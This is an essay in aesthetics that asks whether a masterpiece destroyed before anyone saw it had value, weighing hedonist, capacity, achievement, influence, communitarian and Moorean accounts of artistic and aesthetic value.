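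### Works that nobody enjoys

Some great works are not enjoyable in any ordinary sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Toni Morrison's *Beloved* and Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian* as examples, and suggests that taking pleasure in such books may even seem perverse. Hedonists have extended their theory in two ways to cover such works.

Kendall Walton thinks that aesthetic pleasure typically includes pleasure in admiring something. A viewer horrified by Picasso's *Guernica*, which depicts the bombing of a Basque town, may also take pleasure in admiring how Picasso has horrified her, and she could not have this pleasure without the horror.

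Jerrold Levinson and Robert Stecker instead allow that some unpleasant experiences are worth having. On their view, pleasure is still the usual ground of aesthetic value, but shock or despair can sometimes take its place. People are often glad to have seen a disturbing play that they didn't enjoy at all. This wider view is called aesthetic experientialism, and Peacocke's theory widens it further by counting every kind of value an experience can have.

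Shelley, in *The Default Theory of Aesthetic Value* (2019), rejects both extensions. If you tell him that you exercise because it gives you pleasure, he may be surprised by your taste, but he understands why you value exercise. If you tell him that *Guernica* is good because it disorients people, he still needs to know what is good about being disoriented. You might then mention the painting's moral eloquence, but that is a feature of the painting and not of the experience, since eloquent paintings don't give people eloquent experiences.

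This seems to me a serious difficulty for Levinson and Stecker. People do value some painful experiences, such as sitting with a dying friend, and they can usually explain why, but their explanation will be mostly about the friend.

Shelley objects to Walton that people take pleasure in admiring many things that are not aesthetic achievements. Baseball fans admired Joe DiMaggio for his graceful play and for getting a hit in 56 consecutive games. Only the pleasure of admiring his grace seems aesthetic, and the obvious reason is that grace has aesthetic value and a long hitting streak does not. If that is the reason, we need to know what has aesthetic value before we can identify the aesthetic pleasures, and Walton's explanation has the order backwards.

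### The glass that never broke

Whichever experiences count, someone who explains aesthetic value as a capacity to provide them has a simple answer to the lost-artwork objection. A wine glass that melts in a furnace without ever having broken was still fragile, because it would have broken if dropped. Similarly, until it burned, the canvas had the capacity to delight people who looked at it properly. Simoniti's *Beauty and power* defends a view of this general kind, on which aesthetic properties are powers that objects really have.

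A capacity theorist can also say that painting B is better than painting A, and better than the kitten picture, because it would give each attentive visitor more. The number of visitors makes no difference. Unlike the consequentialist, the capacity theorist has a reason to ignore the risk of fire from the studio's wiring, since it doesn't change what a picture would offer someone who saw it.

If art is good for the experience it can give, a work locked in a studio is still good, just as a glass locked in a safe is still fragile. The same is true of a symphony that nobody played, although a complete experience of the music presumably includes knowing how the composer wrote it, and listeners who knew this might find it less rewarding.

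It is harder to say whether a work can give pleasure when looking at it would destroy the viewer or the work. A glass packed in foam is fragile even though it wouldn't break if you dropped it, because the foam merely gets in the way. We could think of Leonardo's lethal painting like this. The ray kills the viewers and leaves the picture as it was, so a viewer with the right shield might still enjoy it. But the canvas painted in the dark turns black as soon as light touches it, because of its own pigment. It is more like a glass that turns to rubber at the slightest impact, which we would not call fragile, since the glass itself prevents the break.

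A defender who says that people would have loved the dark canvas if the pigment had been stable is describing a different canvas. If we may alter an object before asking what it could do for viewers, a blank canvas also has the capacity to delight them, because we could paint it. She could plausibly say instead that the *design* was good, meaning the arrangement of colours the painter had in mind. But the design could survive the fire in someone's memory or in a sketch, and the question was about the canvas.

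The capacity account is also weaker for a world where nobody able to appreciate anything ever exists. Perhaps mountains at dawn would still be able to please in such a world, just as a glass would be fragile in a world without hammers or hard floors. But whether mountains please depends on who is watching, unlike whether a glass breaks. We can imagine creatures who find mountains tedious and gravel enchanting. Mohan Matthen, a present-day hedonist, argues in *Aesthetic Hedonism* that culture shapes people's responses and their responses determine value, so similar objects can differ in value for different audiences. In *Aesthetic Value* he says that Pythagoras's proof lacks aesthetic value for someone who understands it perfectly but doesn't care for geometry. If he is right, the unseen mountains have value relative to people like us and none relative to the lovers of gravel, and nothing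 in that world favours either audience. The capacity account fits the painter's canvas better, because she belonged to a culture and painted for people who see as she did.

A defender could avoid some of these problems by saying that beautiful things *merit* pleasure, whether or not they would produce it. King, in *Response-Dependence and Aesthetic Theory*, distinguishes theories about the responses things would produce from theories about the responses they merit, and thinks the second kind has advantages, though it has problems too. Leonardo's lethal painting could then merit pleasure even though nobody could live to feel it. But a hedonist who says this has to explain what makes a picture merit pleasure. It can't be the pleasure the picture gives, since the lethal painting merits pleasure without giving any.

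### What is an unused capacity worth?

A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, and the canvas could likewise have had the capacity to give pleasure or other experiences without anyone ever seeing it. But the comparison doesn't show that this capacity was worth anything, since fragility usually isn't.

If experiences are the only things good for their own sake, a masterpiece destroyed unseen is like excellent medicine lost in a shipwreck. The medicine could have cured a thousand people, but it cured nobody, and the world was hardly better for its existence. A hedonist of this sort can say that the painting had a great deal to offer and was better than others, but not that its existence was a good thing in the end. Beardsley's formula doesn't help her, because it refers to the value an object has in virtue of its capacity and so assumes that the capacity gives it some value.

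I think she does better if she talks about reasons. Hedonism was appealing partly because it explains why people have reason to seek out beautiful things. While the canvas stood on its easel, the neighbour had a reason to go in and look at it, even though she didn't know this. Anyone who could have prevented the fire had a reason to do so. These reasons existed although nobody acted on them, and it makes sense to say the canvas was valuable because it gave people such reasons.

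But if an artwork's value lies in the reasons people have to look at it, its value should shrink when those reasons do. Nobody has a reason to turn on the lamp to look at the canvas painted in the dark, since there would be nothing to see. People have a strong reason to stay out of the room with Leonardo's painting, because it is lethal. In the world without viewers, there is nobody to have reasons. Anyone who still thinks the lethal masterpiece is as good as a harmless one must think its value goes beyond the reasons people have to look at it.

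### Could a drug do the same?

If a painting is valuable for the experience it can give, anything else that gave the same experience should be just as valuable. Van der Berg illustrates this objection with a designer drug and a virtual-reality headset. Suppose a headset happens to show its wearer exactly what the painter saw on her last evening in the studio. Then the fire seems to have destroyed nothing we can't get elsewhere, and people seem to have had no better reason to save the canvas than to buy the headset.

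Hedonists usually reply that we cannot separate the experience from its object. Stang, for instance, holds that artworks are "essential constituents of the finally valuable experiences they afford". Someone who wears the headset hasn't seen the canvas, just as someone who hallucinates a talk with her brother hasn't talked to him, however real it seemed.

This is true, but it matters only if the presence of the real painting makes the experience more valuable. Talking to your brother is better than hallucinating it partly because *he* matters to you. If seeing the real canvas is better than wearing the headset because the canvas matters, then the canvas seems to have had some value before anyone looked at it. Hedonists can instead say that only the feel of the experience counts, but then they can't explain why seeing the real canvas would be better than wearing the headset.

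Some who value art this way are not troubled by the objection. Stecker accepts that aesthetic value is instrumental, and one could add that most people already settle for recordings of music. But they don't usually think that a recording as good as the concert makes an orchestra pointless.

### The Chardins and the thriller

Another objection is about motives. Dominic Lopes imagines people coming across Chardin's quiet domestic scenes in the Louvre. They enjoy the paintings only if they aren't looking at them in order to enjoy themselves. Van der Berg has a similar example of a drummer who falls into a good rhythm, turns his attention to how pleasant it is, and loses both the rhythm and the pleasure. In such cases people have an aesthetic reason to do something, but the pleasure that is supposed to explain the reason can't be what motivates them.

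Lopes admits that hedonists could accept that some aesthetic pleasures come only to people who aren't seeking pleasure. They could again distinguish a criterion from a decision procedure. Pleasure may be what makes looking at the Chardins worthwhile, even if visitors should think about the jug and the light on the tablecloth. Lopes says hedonism would then lose much of its appeal, which came partly from its simple picture of people who go to art for pleasure. I doubt that it would lose much. Lopes makes the claim only about *some* aesthetic pleasures, and people who take up a hobby to be happier often have to forget about happiness while they are doing it. The objection also doesn't affect the burned canvas, which could have had the capacity to please even if it pleased only people who weren't looking for pleasure.

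Shelley's objection about overrated works is more serious. Suppose a thriller gives 3 units of pleasure to an accurate reader and 8 to a reader who misses its clichés and mistakes its confusion for depth. Beardsley's second formula correctly puts the book's value at 3. But if pleasure is what gives people reasons to read, the second reader seems to have no aesthetic reason to read more accurately, and a good reason not to. Hedonists can explain why it is a pity to underrate a great novel, since the reader misses some pleasure, but they can't explain in the same way what is wrong with overrating a poor one. Shelley says that hedonists have one mechanism for explaining value and another for explaining mistakes about it, and that the two never work at the same time.

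Nguyen and Strohl, in *Building a Better Aesthetic Hedonism* (2024), reply that hedonists should consider a person's whole aesthetic life instead of single encounters with works. They argue that, on this view, she has good reasons to care about judging correctly, even when that means less pleasure in the short run. For example, a reader who can't tell a deep book from a muddled one will choose her next twenty books badly, and may give up on a difficult novel she would have come to love.

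This is a good reply for most readers. But it makes accuracy valuable only as a means to later pleasure, so it doesn't apply to someone who is dying and reading her last book. If the thriller gives her 8 units of pleasure, a hedonist has to say she has no aesthetic reason to see it as it is. Many people would rightly leave her alone with it out of kindness. They might still think she was missing something about the book, and that the person in the next bed who read *Middlemarch* well had more of what people want from literature, even if he enjoyed himself less.

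### Does a work please because it is good?

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. We can ask a similar question about art and pleasure. Hedonists say that works have aesthetic value because they please people, and their critics say that works please people because they have aesthetic value. Both sides can agree that good art generally gives pleasure, so that fact doesn't support either view over the other.

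Susan Wolf compares George Eliot's *Middlemarch* with Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*. *Middlemarch* is the better novel, but most people apparently enjoy *The Da Vinci Code* more. Hedonists can reply that only correct and complete readings count, and that someone who read both books that way would enjoy *Middlemarch* more. Wolf then asks why. Presumably it is because this reader notices the complex structure, the quality of the prose, the depth of the characters and the insight into society. But a reader who notices all this seems to be noticing how good the book is. David Davies makes the same point about a Turner painting, which he experienced differently once he understood it. He thinks his experience changed because he had become aware of a value the painting already had.

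The hedonist may reply that the book is good because its structure and insight please the reader who notices them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that she would then fully experience everything that makes the book good without experiencing its goodness. I don't find this so strange, since someone can taste every ingredient that makes a soup nourishing without tasting the nourishment.

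A better test is to consider what would happen if people changed. If human digestion changed, the same soup might no longer be nourishing. Similarly, human taste could change so that the best readers still noticed everything in *Middlemarch* but no longer enjoyed its insight, and loved the cliffhangers in *The Da Vinci Code*. A hedonist who says that *Middlemarch* would then be the worse novel is treating novels like soup, and few admirers of *Middlemarch* will agree with her. If she says that such people are no longer ideal readers, because they fail to enjoy what deserves enjoyment, she is using the quality of the novel to choose the readers. She could also tie the standard to readers as they are now, but then she has to explain why their taste should take priority over their descendants' taste.

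Shelley concludes that beauty needs no more explaining than pleasure does. If someone says she values a painting because it is beautiful, you may wonder how she can find it beautiful, but not why she values what she finds beautiful. This is a step towards aesthetic primitivism, the view that aesthetic value is basic. An experientialist who wants to avoid that step has to explain how a work's value can come from experiences that already seem to depend on that value.

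### Grant's way out of the circle

Watkins and Shelley put the problem as a dilemma. An experience of a painting must be good for some reason. If it is good because it is an experience of that painting, the natural explanation is that the painting is good, and the account is circular. If it is good for another reason, such as how it feels, a drug could produce an experience that was good for the same reason, and the drug would be as valuable as the painting.

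Grant thinks an experientialist can answer both objections. He answers the one about the drug by saying that a work gets its merit only from experiences *of* it. If a drug makes you hallucinate van Gogh's *Starry Night*, you don't see the drug, so the value of your experience gives the drug no artistic merit. This is right, but if the two experiences are equally good because they feel the same, the drug's lack of artistic merit gives you no reason to go and see the painting instead.

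His reply to the charge of circularity is more interesting. He limits experientialism to artistic merit and makes two claims about it:

1. A work has artistic merit because the experience of appreciating it has final value.
2. That experience has final value because the work has final value.

A painting's beauty and imaginativeness make it good for its own sake. It is good in itself to appreciate something that is good for its own sake, as when parents take the time to notice that their children are happy. Because it is good to appreciate the painting, the painting is good art. This explanation is not circular, because artistic merit is different from final value, which is being good for its own sake. Freedom, for example, may have final value, but it has no artistic merit.

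Grant distinguishes a painting's merits, such as beauty and skill, from the overall merit they give it. Beauty can make a painting worth looking at without our first having to know that the painting is good art, just as a beautiful sunset is worth watching although it has no artistic merit. Grant uses this distinction to answer the objection that it is circular to explain a painting's merit by the value of looking at it, since looking at a good painting is worthwhile precisely because it is good art.

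This version of experientialism also answers several of the earlier objections. The shock people feel at *Guernica* can be valuable without any pleasure, because being shocked is part of appreciating the painting's moral eloquence. Audiences have a lot of fun watching *The Room*, a famously incompetent film, but the fun is valuable as fun, not as appreciation of anything good in the film. On Grant's view, what matters is appreciating what is really good, and the extra pleasure that the misled reader of the thriller gets from a mistake adds nothing to that.

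So Grant does escape the circle, but it is harder to see why he needs to appeal to the experience. If beauty and imaginativeness already make the canvas good for its own sake, they might also make it good art, regardless of the value of looking at it. Grant answers that painters make pictures for people to look at, and novelists write books for people to read. A thing is generally good of its kind if it serves the purpose people make that kind of thing for, as a knife is good if it cuts well. Nick Zangwill and Matthew Kieran object that people also make sculptures to bury with the dead and write poems they never mean to show anyone. Grant replies that daggers are for stabbing even though some of them are purely ceremonial. By the same reasoning, the canvas would be for looking at even if the painter had never intended to let anyone into her studio.

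Grant admits that this argument does not establish his conclusion. People make vaccines to give immunity, but a vaccine's quality depends on how well it immunises, not on how much the immunity is worth. A frightening story might likewise be good art because it frightens readers effectively, whatever the value of being frightened. Grant also describes a bad novelist, gifted at mathematics, who puts an elegant geometrical proof into her book. The proof may make the book more valuable for its own sake and give readers something worth appreciating, but it doesn't make the book a better novel. So only some valuable features count towards artistic merit, and Grant leaves open which ones do.

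Grant's theory implies that the burned canvas was good art. The canvas was good for its own sake because it was beautiful and imaginative, and it would have been good to appreciate it. But this argument relies mainly on the claim that the canvas was good for its own sake, which doesn't mention experience. A hedonist who wants to explain the canvas's value by what it offered viewers can't use that claim, and someone who agrees with Stang that artworks are not valuable for their own sake will reject it. Grant himself thinks it needs more scrutiny. Without it, an experientialist must again explain why seeing the painting is better than taking the drug.

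## Insight, achievement and community as partial accounts

People often praise a work without mentioning what it is like to experience it. They say that a novel taught them something, or that a painter did what nobody had managed before. Philosophers have based accounts of artistic value on such praise, and these accounts differ on the value of the canvas burned unseen.

### What a novel can teach

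In George Eliot's *Middlemarch*, a young doctor named Lydgate comes to a provincial town with high principles and loses them through small compromises, mostly about money. Readers can learn from him how decent people come to do things they once despised, and many would say this is part of what makes the book good. The idea that works have cognitive value, meaning value as sources of knowledge or understanding, also makes sense of the common complaint that a well-made film is false to life.

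But truth by itself is not an artistic merit. A census return contains more truths about provincial England than *Middlemarch* does, and Dante's *Divine Comedy* is no worse for putting the Earth at the centre of the universe. Kubala notes in *Non-Monotonic Theories of Aesthetic Value* that someone could even deny that cognitive value ever adds to aesthetic value. That seems too strong. If people never declined as Lydgate does, the novel would be less good, because its readers would only think they had understood something. Still, a one-sentence summary of his decline would be as true as the novel and worth very little. Truth seems to count when readers see it through the plot and characters.

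If the lost masterpiece was a novel, its value might lie in its insight. If that value depended on somebody learning from it, the novel had almost none, since only the author ever read it. Its value could instead lie in its capacity to teach, which it had even unread. But what a book can teach depends on what its readers don't already know. If every schoolchild learned how small compromises ruin people, *Middlemarch* would have less to teach them but would be no worse as a novel. A defender of the insight account can reply that the insight is in the book whether or not anyone needs it, as valid steps are in a proof. On this view the unread novel keeps its value, but that value doesn't consist in anything the book does for readers.

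### Understanding the work itself

Learning about the world from a novel is different from understanding the novel. Kubala (2025), in *Art, Understanding, and Mystery*, defines artistic understanding as grasping, as such, the features that make a work good or bad. A teacher who understands why Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* is extraordinary can answer a student's new question about it, unlike someone who has only heard that it is extraordinary. Alison Hills, whose account Kubala takes as representative, thinks this understanding is valuable for its own sake. Such understanding mirrors the world, since it captures how the book's goodness depends on its other features.

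Some artists and critics think it is better not to understand art. The art historian James Elkins complains that his learning is "slowly corroding" his ability to respond to paintings with full emotion. Kubala answers that there is no general reason to avoid understanding, because if even one person can learn a great deal about paintings and still be moved by them, others can try to do the same. This may be little comfort to Elkins, who might try and fail.

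Alexander Nehamas holds that we love only the art we don't yet fully understand, which suggests that understanding a work completely would end a valuable relationship with it. But by "full understanding" he means no longer wanting to learn more about the work. Kubala replies that losing interest in a painting is not a way of understanding it, and this seems right.

The value of artistic understanding can't explain why the burned canvas was good, because understanding the canvas would have meant understanding its value. Kubala suggests that understanding a Matisse is better than understanding a Kinkade, one of the cosy cottage scenes that sell as prints, arguably because the Matisse is the better work. If so, the value of understanding a painting depends on the value of the painting.

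### Every benefit of an experience

Peacocke's theory, which she calls aesthetic liberalism, counts the insight an experience offers as well as the pleasure, provided the benefit is distinctive, meaning that a description of the work would provide much less of it, or none. Her example is the 420-foot Spring Temple Buddha in Henan. People who stand beneath it are likely to feel tiny, which can be dizzying and unpleasant but can also humble them or make them think about their place in the universe. Reading that the statue is 420 feet tall won't have the same effect.

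She also counts benefits that come after the experience. A film about grief may make its viewers more empathic, and a painful picture may teach them what some feeling is like. This gives her an answer to Shelley's question about what is good about being disoriented by *Guernica*. The disorientation may be good for what it leads to, even if nothing about it is good in itself.

One worry is that too much will count as aesthetic value. Peacocke accepts that an ugly diagram has aesthetic value if it lets people grasp a complicated structure at a glance, since beauty is only one kind of aesthetic value. A harder case is a dreadful statue, typical of eighteenth-century Martian art, that shows visitors how dreadful Martian art was. She suggests that this lesson is not strictly part of a correct and complete experience of the statue. That is plausible, because the statue isn't *about* Martian art.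 But then we need to know what a work is about, as well as how people benefit from it, to say which benefits count.

On this theory the canvas was good because someone could have had a valuable experience of it. But this verdict is less secure for the further benefits than it was for pleasure. Suppose the canvas would have made anyone who saw it braver. Courage is useful in a firefighter but dangerous in a bank robber, so whether the experience would have done any good depends on who saw the canvas and what they did afterwards. Peacocke could specify typical viewers in ordinary circumstances. But it is odd if we have to know what sort of people live nearby before we can say how good a painting is.

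### What the artist did

Liberalism gives no special place to artists, since a cliff could humble people just as the Buddha does. On an achievement account, a work's value lies in what its maker did. Andy Warhol's *Brillo Boxes* look more or less like the cartons in which Brillo pads were shipped to shops. If they deserve more attention than the cartons, the reason must have something to do with what Warhol did in making and exhibiting them. David Davies goes further in *Art as Performance* (2004) and identifies the work of art with the artist's performance rather than the object it produces.

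The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a similar distinction about lives. According to Metapsychology's *Dworkin and His Critics*, he rejected the "impact model", on which a life is good to the degree that it makes the world better, and preferred a "challenge model", on which a life has value as a performance. The speaker who introduces him in the Carnegie Council's *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011) interprets him as saying that we can't separate the value of what someone creates from the act of creating it. In a passage Kubala quotes, Dworkin likewise says we can measure artistic achievement only as a response to an artistic situation and tradition. That would explain why people value an original above a perfect forgery, since the forger was responding to a different situation.

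This account seems to suit the burned canvas very well. The painter had finished her performance before the fire started, so the fire could not undo it, just as sweeping the pieces off a chessboard cannot undo a brilliant game.

But whether her achievement was complete depends on what she was trying to do. If painting is partly an attempt to reach viewers, she was like a speaker in an empty hall, who may have written a fine speech but hasn't persuaded anyone. A defender can reply that making something that *would* reach people is achievement enough. On that view the canvas is good, but partly because of what it could do for viewers.

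It is also hard to say what counts as success. Nobody would call the canvas that Balzac's deluded master ruined an artistic achievement, however much skill and devotion he put into it. It seems we must know that a painting is good before we can credit the painter with an achievement. A defender could instead define success as solving a problem, such as how to paint movement, but would then have to explain why the problem was worth solving. Achievement also cannot explain the beauty of the Grand Canyon, since nobody made the canyon.

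### Influence on later art

When Picasso painted *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon* in 1907, his friends were dismayed, and a Russian collector who admired him said, almost in tears, that it was a loss for French painting. Kulka (2022), in *On the Relative Unimportance of Aesthetic Value in Evaluating Visual Arts*, points out that critics who now call the picture a turning point in the history of art still find serious faults in it, including unpleasant colour, a confused composition and a jumble of styles. Only two of the five heads match their bodies.

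Kulka thinks these critics are consistent because they are judging two different things. The picture's aesthetic value, which depends on features such as colour and composition, is modest by Picasso's standards, but its "artistic value" is immense. Kulka uses this term for the significance of the picture's innovation for the art world and its potential for later art, so it is narrower than artistic merit as defined earlier.

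Kulka also argues from prices that innovation usually matters more than beauty. Manet's *Le Déjeuner sur l'herbe* and Ford Madox Brown's *An English Autumn Afternoon* both show people relaxing in the country, and the critic James Ackerman judged them about equally good aesthetically. Kulka guesses that the Manet would fetch over a hundred million dollars at auction and the Brown no more than a hundred thousand. Beauty doesn't explain that gap, but the Manet may be a thousand times more important. The price gap is weak evidence, though, because when rich buyers compete for one famous canvas, a small difference in quality, or merely in fame, can produce an enormous difference in price.

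The word "potential" suggests that the burned canvas might also have had great artistic value, since it might have started a movement if anyone had seen it. Kulka says that judging this value takes hindsight, which could mean only that nobody can *know* a work's potential until later. But he also says that the value itself can rise as a work influences more generations of artists, and he uses this to explain why prices go up. That makes actual influence part of the value. If a neighbour of Picasso's had made the same innovation in the same month and lost the canvas in a fire, the two pictures would have started with the same potential, but only Picasso's would have gained value.

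Part of what Kulka cares about survives a fire. Whether a canvas is innovative depends on how it differs from earlier works, and burning it doesn't change those differences. But it is doubtful that an innovation can matter much to the art world if no other artist hears of it.

Influence can't fully explain an artwork's value, because some influence is bad. A picture that inspired a century of bad, sentimental paintings would be very influential. If we count only good influence, we need another account of what makes the later pictures good. Kulka has one, since he thinks every artwork must have some aesthetic value. He can also say that the burned canvas was beautiful even though it influenced nobody.

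### Practices, engagement and community

Several recent philosophers start from what people do with art, often together, before turning to the object. Dominic Lopes calls his view the network theory because he sees aesthetic life as a network of social practices, each with its own standards. For example, a step that is emphatic in ballet may be delicate in tap. According to Lopes, people have aesthetic reasons to perform well in these practices, and those reasons get their force from the value of achievement. The theory applies to many activities that hedonists tend to neglect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions choosing a book for a club, hanging a poster and conserving a video game.

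Lopes has a separate account of what makes a feature a merit in an object, which Kubala explains with an example from photography. Suppose Berenice Abbott puts a shot in her book because of its quirky surrealism, and this helps quirkiness spread among modernist photographs. The quirkiness is then a merit of the shot. The burned canvas does badly by this standard, because its features did not spread to other works. But Lopes speaks of what *tends* to spread, and if a tendency is enough even when nothing spreads, the canvas may have had merit. The artist may have performed superbly as a painter, which would be an achievement even if her canvas had no merit in Lopes's sense.

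Thi Nguyen and Matthew Strohl locate the value of encounters with art in engagement, which includes looking, interpreting, pondering and arguing. This explains why people like to work out a puzzling film for themselves instead of reading the answer. Strohl also defends some films that most people call bad, such as *Troll 2* (1990), which has wooden acting and ludicrous dialogue but expresses a director's sincere and absurd sensibility. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this is mainly an account of encounters, not of artworks, so it can't be used to judge how good an unseen canvas was. But Strohl does claim that works have value in their own right to the extent that they *enable* valuable engagement. The canvas could have had this value if an unused capacity to enable engagement is enough.

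On Nick Riggle's communitarian theory, people value things aesthetically in order to form communities in which they support one another's individuality and freedom. A group of friends might learn a pop song, play it badly and argue about it for years. Riggle can explain why people who love a song want others to hear it. In 2022 he wrote that aesthetically good things are *worthy* of this shared practice, and the canvas may well have been worthy of it. In his 2024 version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, a thing has aesthetic value to the extent that engaging with it *promotes* aesthetic community. The canvas promoted none, since the painter worked alone. Riggle could say that engaging with it would have promoted community, but he would then rely on a capacity, as Beardsley did.

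It would be wrong to group the social theories with influence merely for being about other people, because much in each theory depends on whether a work must actually affect people or only be able to.

### When the better work gives us less reason to look

Kubala has a different objection to these theories, which applies even to works that everyone has seen. He thinks the strength of our reasons to appreciate a work varies monotonically with its aesthetic value, so a better work may give us stronger or equally strong reasons, but never weaker ones. The principle covers only reasons that come from the object, such as its wit or elegance. It doesn't cover the special reason a woman may have to return to a song she has loved for years, even if someone records a better version, just as she may have reason not to leave her husband for a better one.

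Suppose a film seems profound but is hollow and manipulative, and viewers spend many rewarding hours finding this out. Someone then re-edits the film to remove the false depth. The new cut is better, but viewers have less to work out. If a film's value is its power to promote engagement, the old cut was more valuable, even though we have more reason to appreciate the new one. Kubala uses this example against an extension of Nguyen's view, because Nguyen himself is mainly concerned with the value of appreciation. Kubala thinks Strohl faces the same problem.

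He makes similar complaints about the other two theories. On Lopes's account of merit, a feature that spreads widely is a merit even if the critics within the practice rightly think it makes works worse. Riggle says people can waste their time on "sucky bands", but it is unclear what the fans of a terrible band are missing if they support one another as warmly as the fans of a good one.

Kubala suggests that Nguyen, Strohl and Riggle should count only the engagement or community that a work's features *merit*, much as hedonists count only the pleasures of correct experience. But he admits that if engagement or community is what ultimately matters, it is hard to see why we should ignore the kind that a work doesn't merit. Hedonists faced the same difficulty with the dying reader who loved her muddled thriller. For Lopes, Kubala recommends giving up the account of merit and keeping the claim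 about achievement.

A communitarian might reply that Kubala begs the question by relying on the habits of critics, who may be too interested in objects. But Riggle and Strohl weaken this reply because they themselves speak of bad art and of directors worthy of admiration.

The monotonicity argument also helps with the lethal Leonardo, whose value seemed to go beyond anyone's reasons to look at it. Kubala mentions the view that people who can't read medieval Japanese still have reason to appreciate untranslated medieval Japanese literature, although practical difficulties defeat that reason. Similarly, the Leonardo's beauty might give people a reason to look at it, even though the danger of death easily defeats that reason. We can then maintain the link between value and reasons, though we still have to explain why beauty gives anyone a reason.

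### The verdicts compared

| Account | Verdict on the burned work |
|---|---|
| Insight | Good if a capacity to teach is enough; nearly worthless if someone has to learn |
| Liberalism (Peacocke) | Good, if the possible experience would have been valuable |
| Achievement | Good, unless success requires viewers |
| Influence (Kulka) | Perhaps innovative and beautiful, but without the value that comes from later influence |
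| Network theory (Lopes) | The painter may have done well; the canvas has merit only if an unused tendency to spread counts |
| Engagement (Nguyen and Strohl) | No encounters with viewers to value; good if it could have enabled them |
| Communitarian theory (Riggle) | Good if it was worthy of shared valuing; not if it had to promote community |

Each account is persuasive about the works that suggest it. Insight is part of what makes *Middlemarch* good, and any explanation of the fame of the *Demoiselles* has to mention its influence. But a feature that makes one work good need not be what makes art good in general. A string quartet may offer no insight and be no worse for it, and a painter may do excellent work by perfecting an old style, without influencing anyone.

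Combining the accounts in a list would cover more works, but we would still need to know why insight and originality belong on the list while a high price does not. Benefit to people isn't enough to explain the difference, because the owner of an expensive painting also benefits from its price.

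## Beauty and art as good in themselves

If benefit to people can't explain why insight and originality count in a work's favour, perhaps good works are good in themselves. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick denied that beauty is good in itself, writing in *The Methods of Ethics* that "no one would consider it rational to aim at the production of beauty" in nature if human beings could never contemplate it.

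Sidgwick knew that people often call beauty objective, but he thought they usually mean that one standard of beauty holds for all minds, not that beauty could exist without any minds. He also accepted that someone may devote himself to making beautiful things without thinking about who will look at them, just as a scholar may care more about the growth of knowledge than about who acquires it. But he expected people who saw the alternatives clearly to agree that beauty is worth seeking only so far as it makes human lives happier or more excellent.

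On this view, painting the canvas was sensible because people might have seen it. But since it burned before anyone did, its existence was good only if working on it made the painter's life happier or more excellent.

G. E. Moore replied to Sidgwick in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), and quoted his two arguments that only happiness is ultimately good. The first is that when we "sit down in a cool hour", we can justify the importance we give to beauty or knowledge only by what it does for the happiness of sentient beings. The second is that people praise such things roughly in proportion to the pleasure they produce, which Sidgwick thinks is obviously true of beauty. He admits that this isn't conclusive, because some cultivated people do treat art and knowledge as ends. Praise for beauty also doesn't seem to be proportional to pleasure, since people don't praise a picture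 of a kitten above a masterpiece just because it is more popular.

### Two worlds that nobody will ever see

Moore considers it rational to aim at beauty that nobody will contemplate. He asks us to imagine a world containing whatever we most admire on this earth, such as mountains, sunsets and stars, arranged so that nothing jars. Then we imagine the ugliest world we can, "simply one heap of filth". No human being has ever lived in either world or ever could. Moore mentions only human beings, but presumably there are no animals to enjoy the beautiful world either. He holds that it is still better for the beautiful world to exist than the ugly one, and that we ought to do what we could to produce it.

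With nobody there, neither world can affect anyone's feelings. So if we still prefer the beautiful world, such effects can't be our reason, and Sidgwick was wrong to look for ultimate ends only in human life. Moore needs only one imaginable case in which the existence of beauty counts for something by itself, however little. He admits that the beautiful world would be better still with people in it to enjoy it, and that in our actual choices some greater good should always come before mere beauty.

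Even if we can trust our verdicts on such remote cases, they would show only that beauty is better than filth, not that it is good. If the filthy world had a value of minus 10 and the beautiful one a value of 0, we should produce the beautiful world if we had to choose, although there would be nothing good about it. To rule this out, we have to consider the beautiful world alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), this is Moore's "method of isolation", in which we ask whether a universe containing only the thing in question would be good. This question is harder, because someone who confidently prefers sunsets to filth might hesitate if the alternative to sunsets were nothing at all.

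The isolation test also suits mountains better than paintings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore thought that a thing's intrinsic value could depend only on properties it has apart from its relations to other things, and isolation removes those relations. If we imagine the burned canvas alone in a universe, it has no painter, departs from no earlier painting and solves no problem that anyone set. Only a coloured surface remains, and we can use the test only to judge whether such a surface would be good by itself. A person might care nothing for the lone surface and still think the painter's canvas was good for its own sake, partly because of what she did in making it.

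### Moore's retreat and Ross's view

Later in *Principia Ethica*, Moore makes his claim much weaker. In "The Ideal", the book's last chapter, he says that the greatest goods by far are personal affection and the enjoyment of beautiful things. He still thinks that the mere existence of beauty has some value, but he calls that value "so small as to be negligible" compared with the value of being conscious of beauty.

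He also suggests defining the beautiful as "that of which the admiring contemplation is good in itself". Calling a canvas beautiful then means that it is a necessary part of something good, namely somebody's seeing and admiring it, not that the canvas itself is good. The burned canvas was beautiful by this definition, because it would have been good for someone to admire it. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the definition has the awkward result that the claim that it is good to contemplate beauty amounts to little more than the claim that it is good to contemplate what it is good to contemplate.

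Moore still thinks it matters whether the beautiful thing is real. In *The Ideal* he imagines a man who spends eternity enjoying beautiful scenery and admirable company, all of it an illusion he takes for reality. Moore thinks this universe would be much worse than one in which the scenery and the people existed, both because it would lack those good things and merely because the man's beliefs would be false.

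Moore can say both things because he accepts a principle of organic unities, that the value of a whole may differ from the total value of its parts. Suppose that admiring a landscape is worth 10 even if the landscape is imaginary, and that a real landscape is worth 1 if nobody sees it. When someone admires the real landscape and knows it is real, the combination may add another 20, making the whole worth 31 rather than 11. If the burned canvas was like the unseen landscape, its existence that night was worth 1.

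Moore can therefore explain more easily than hedonists why seeing the real canvas would be better than wearing the headset. On his view, the extra 20 belongs to seeing the real canvas, so the canvas alone could be worth 1, or even nothing.

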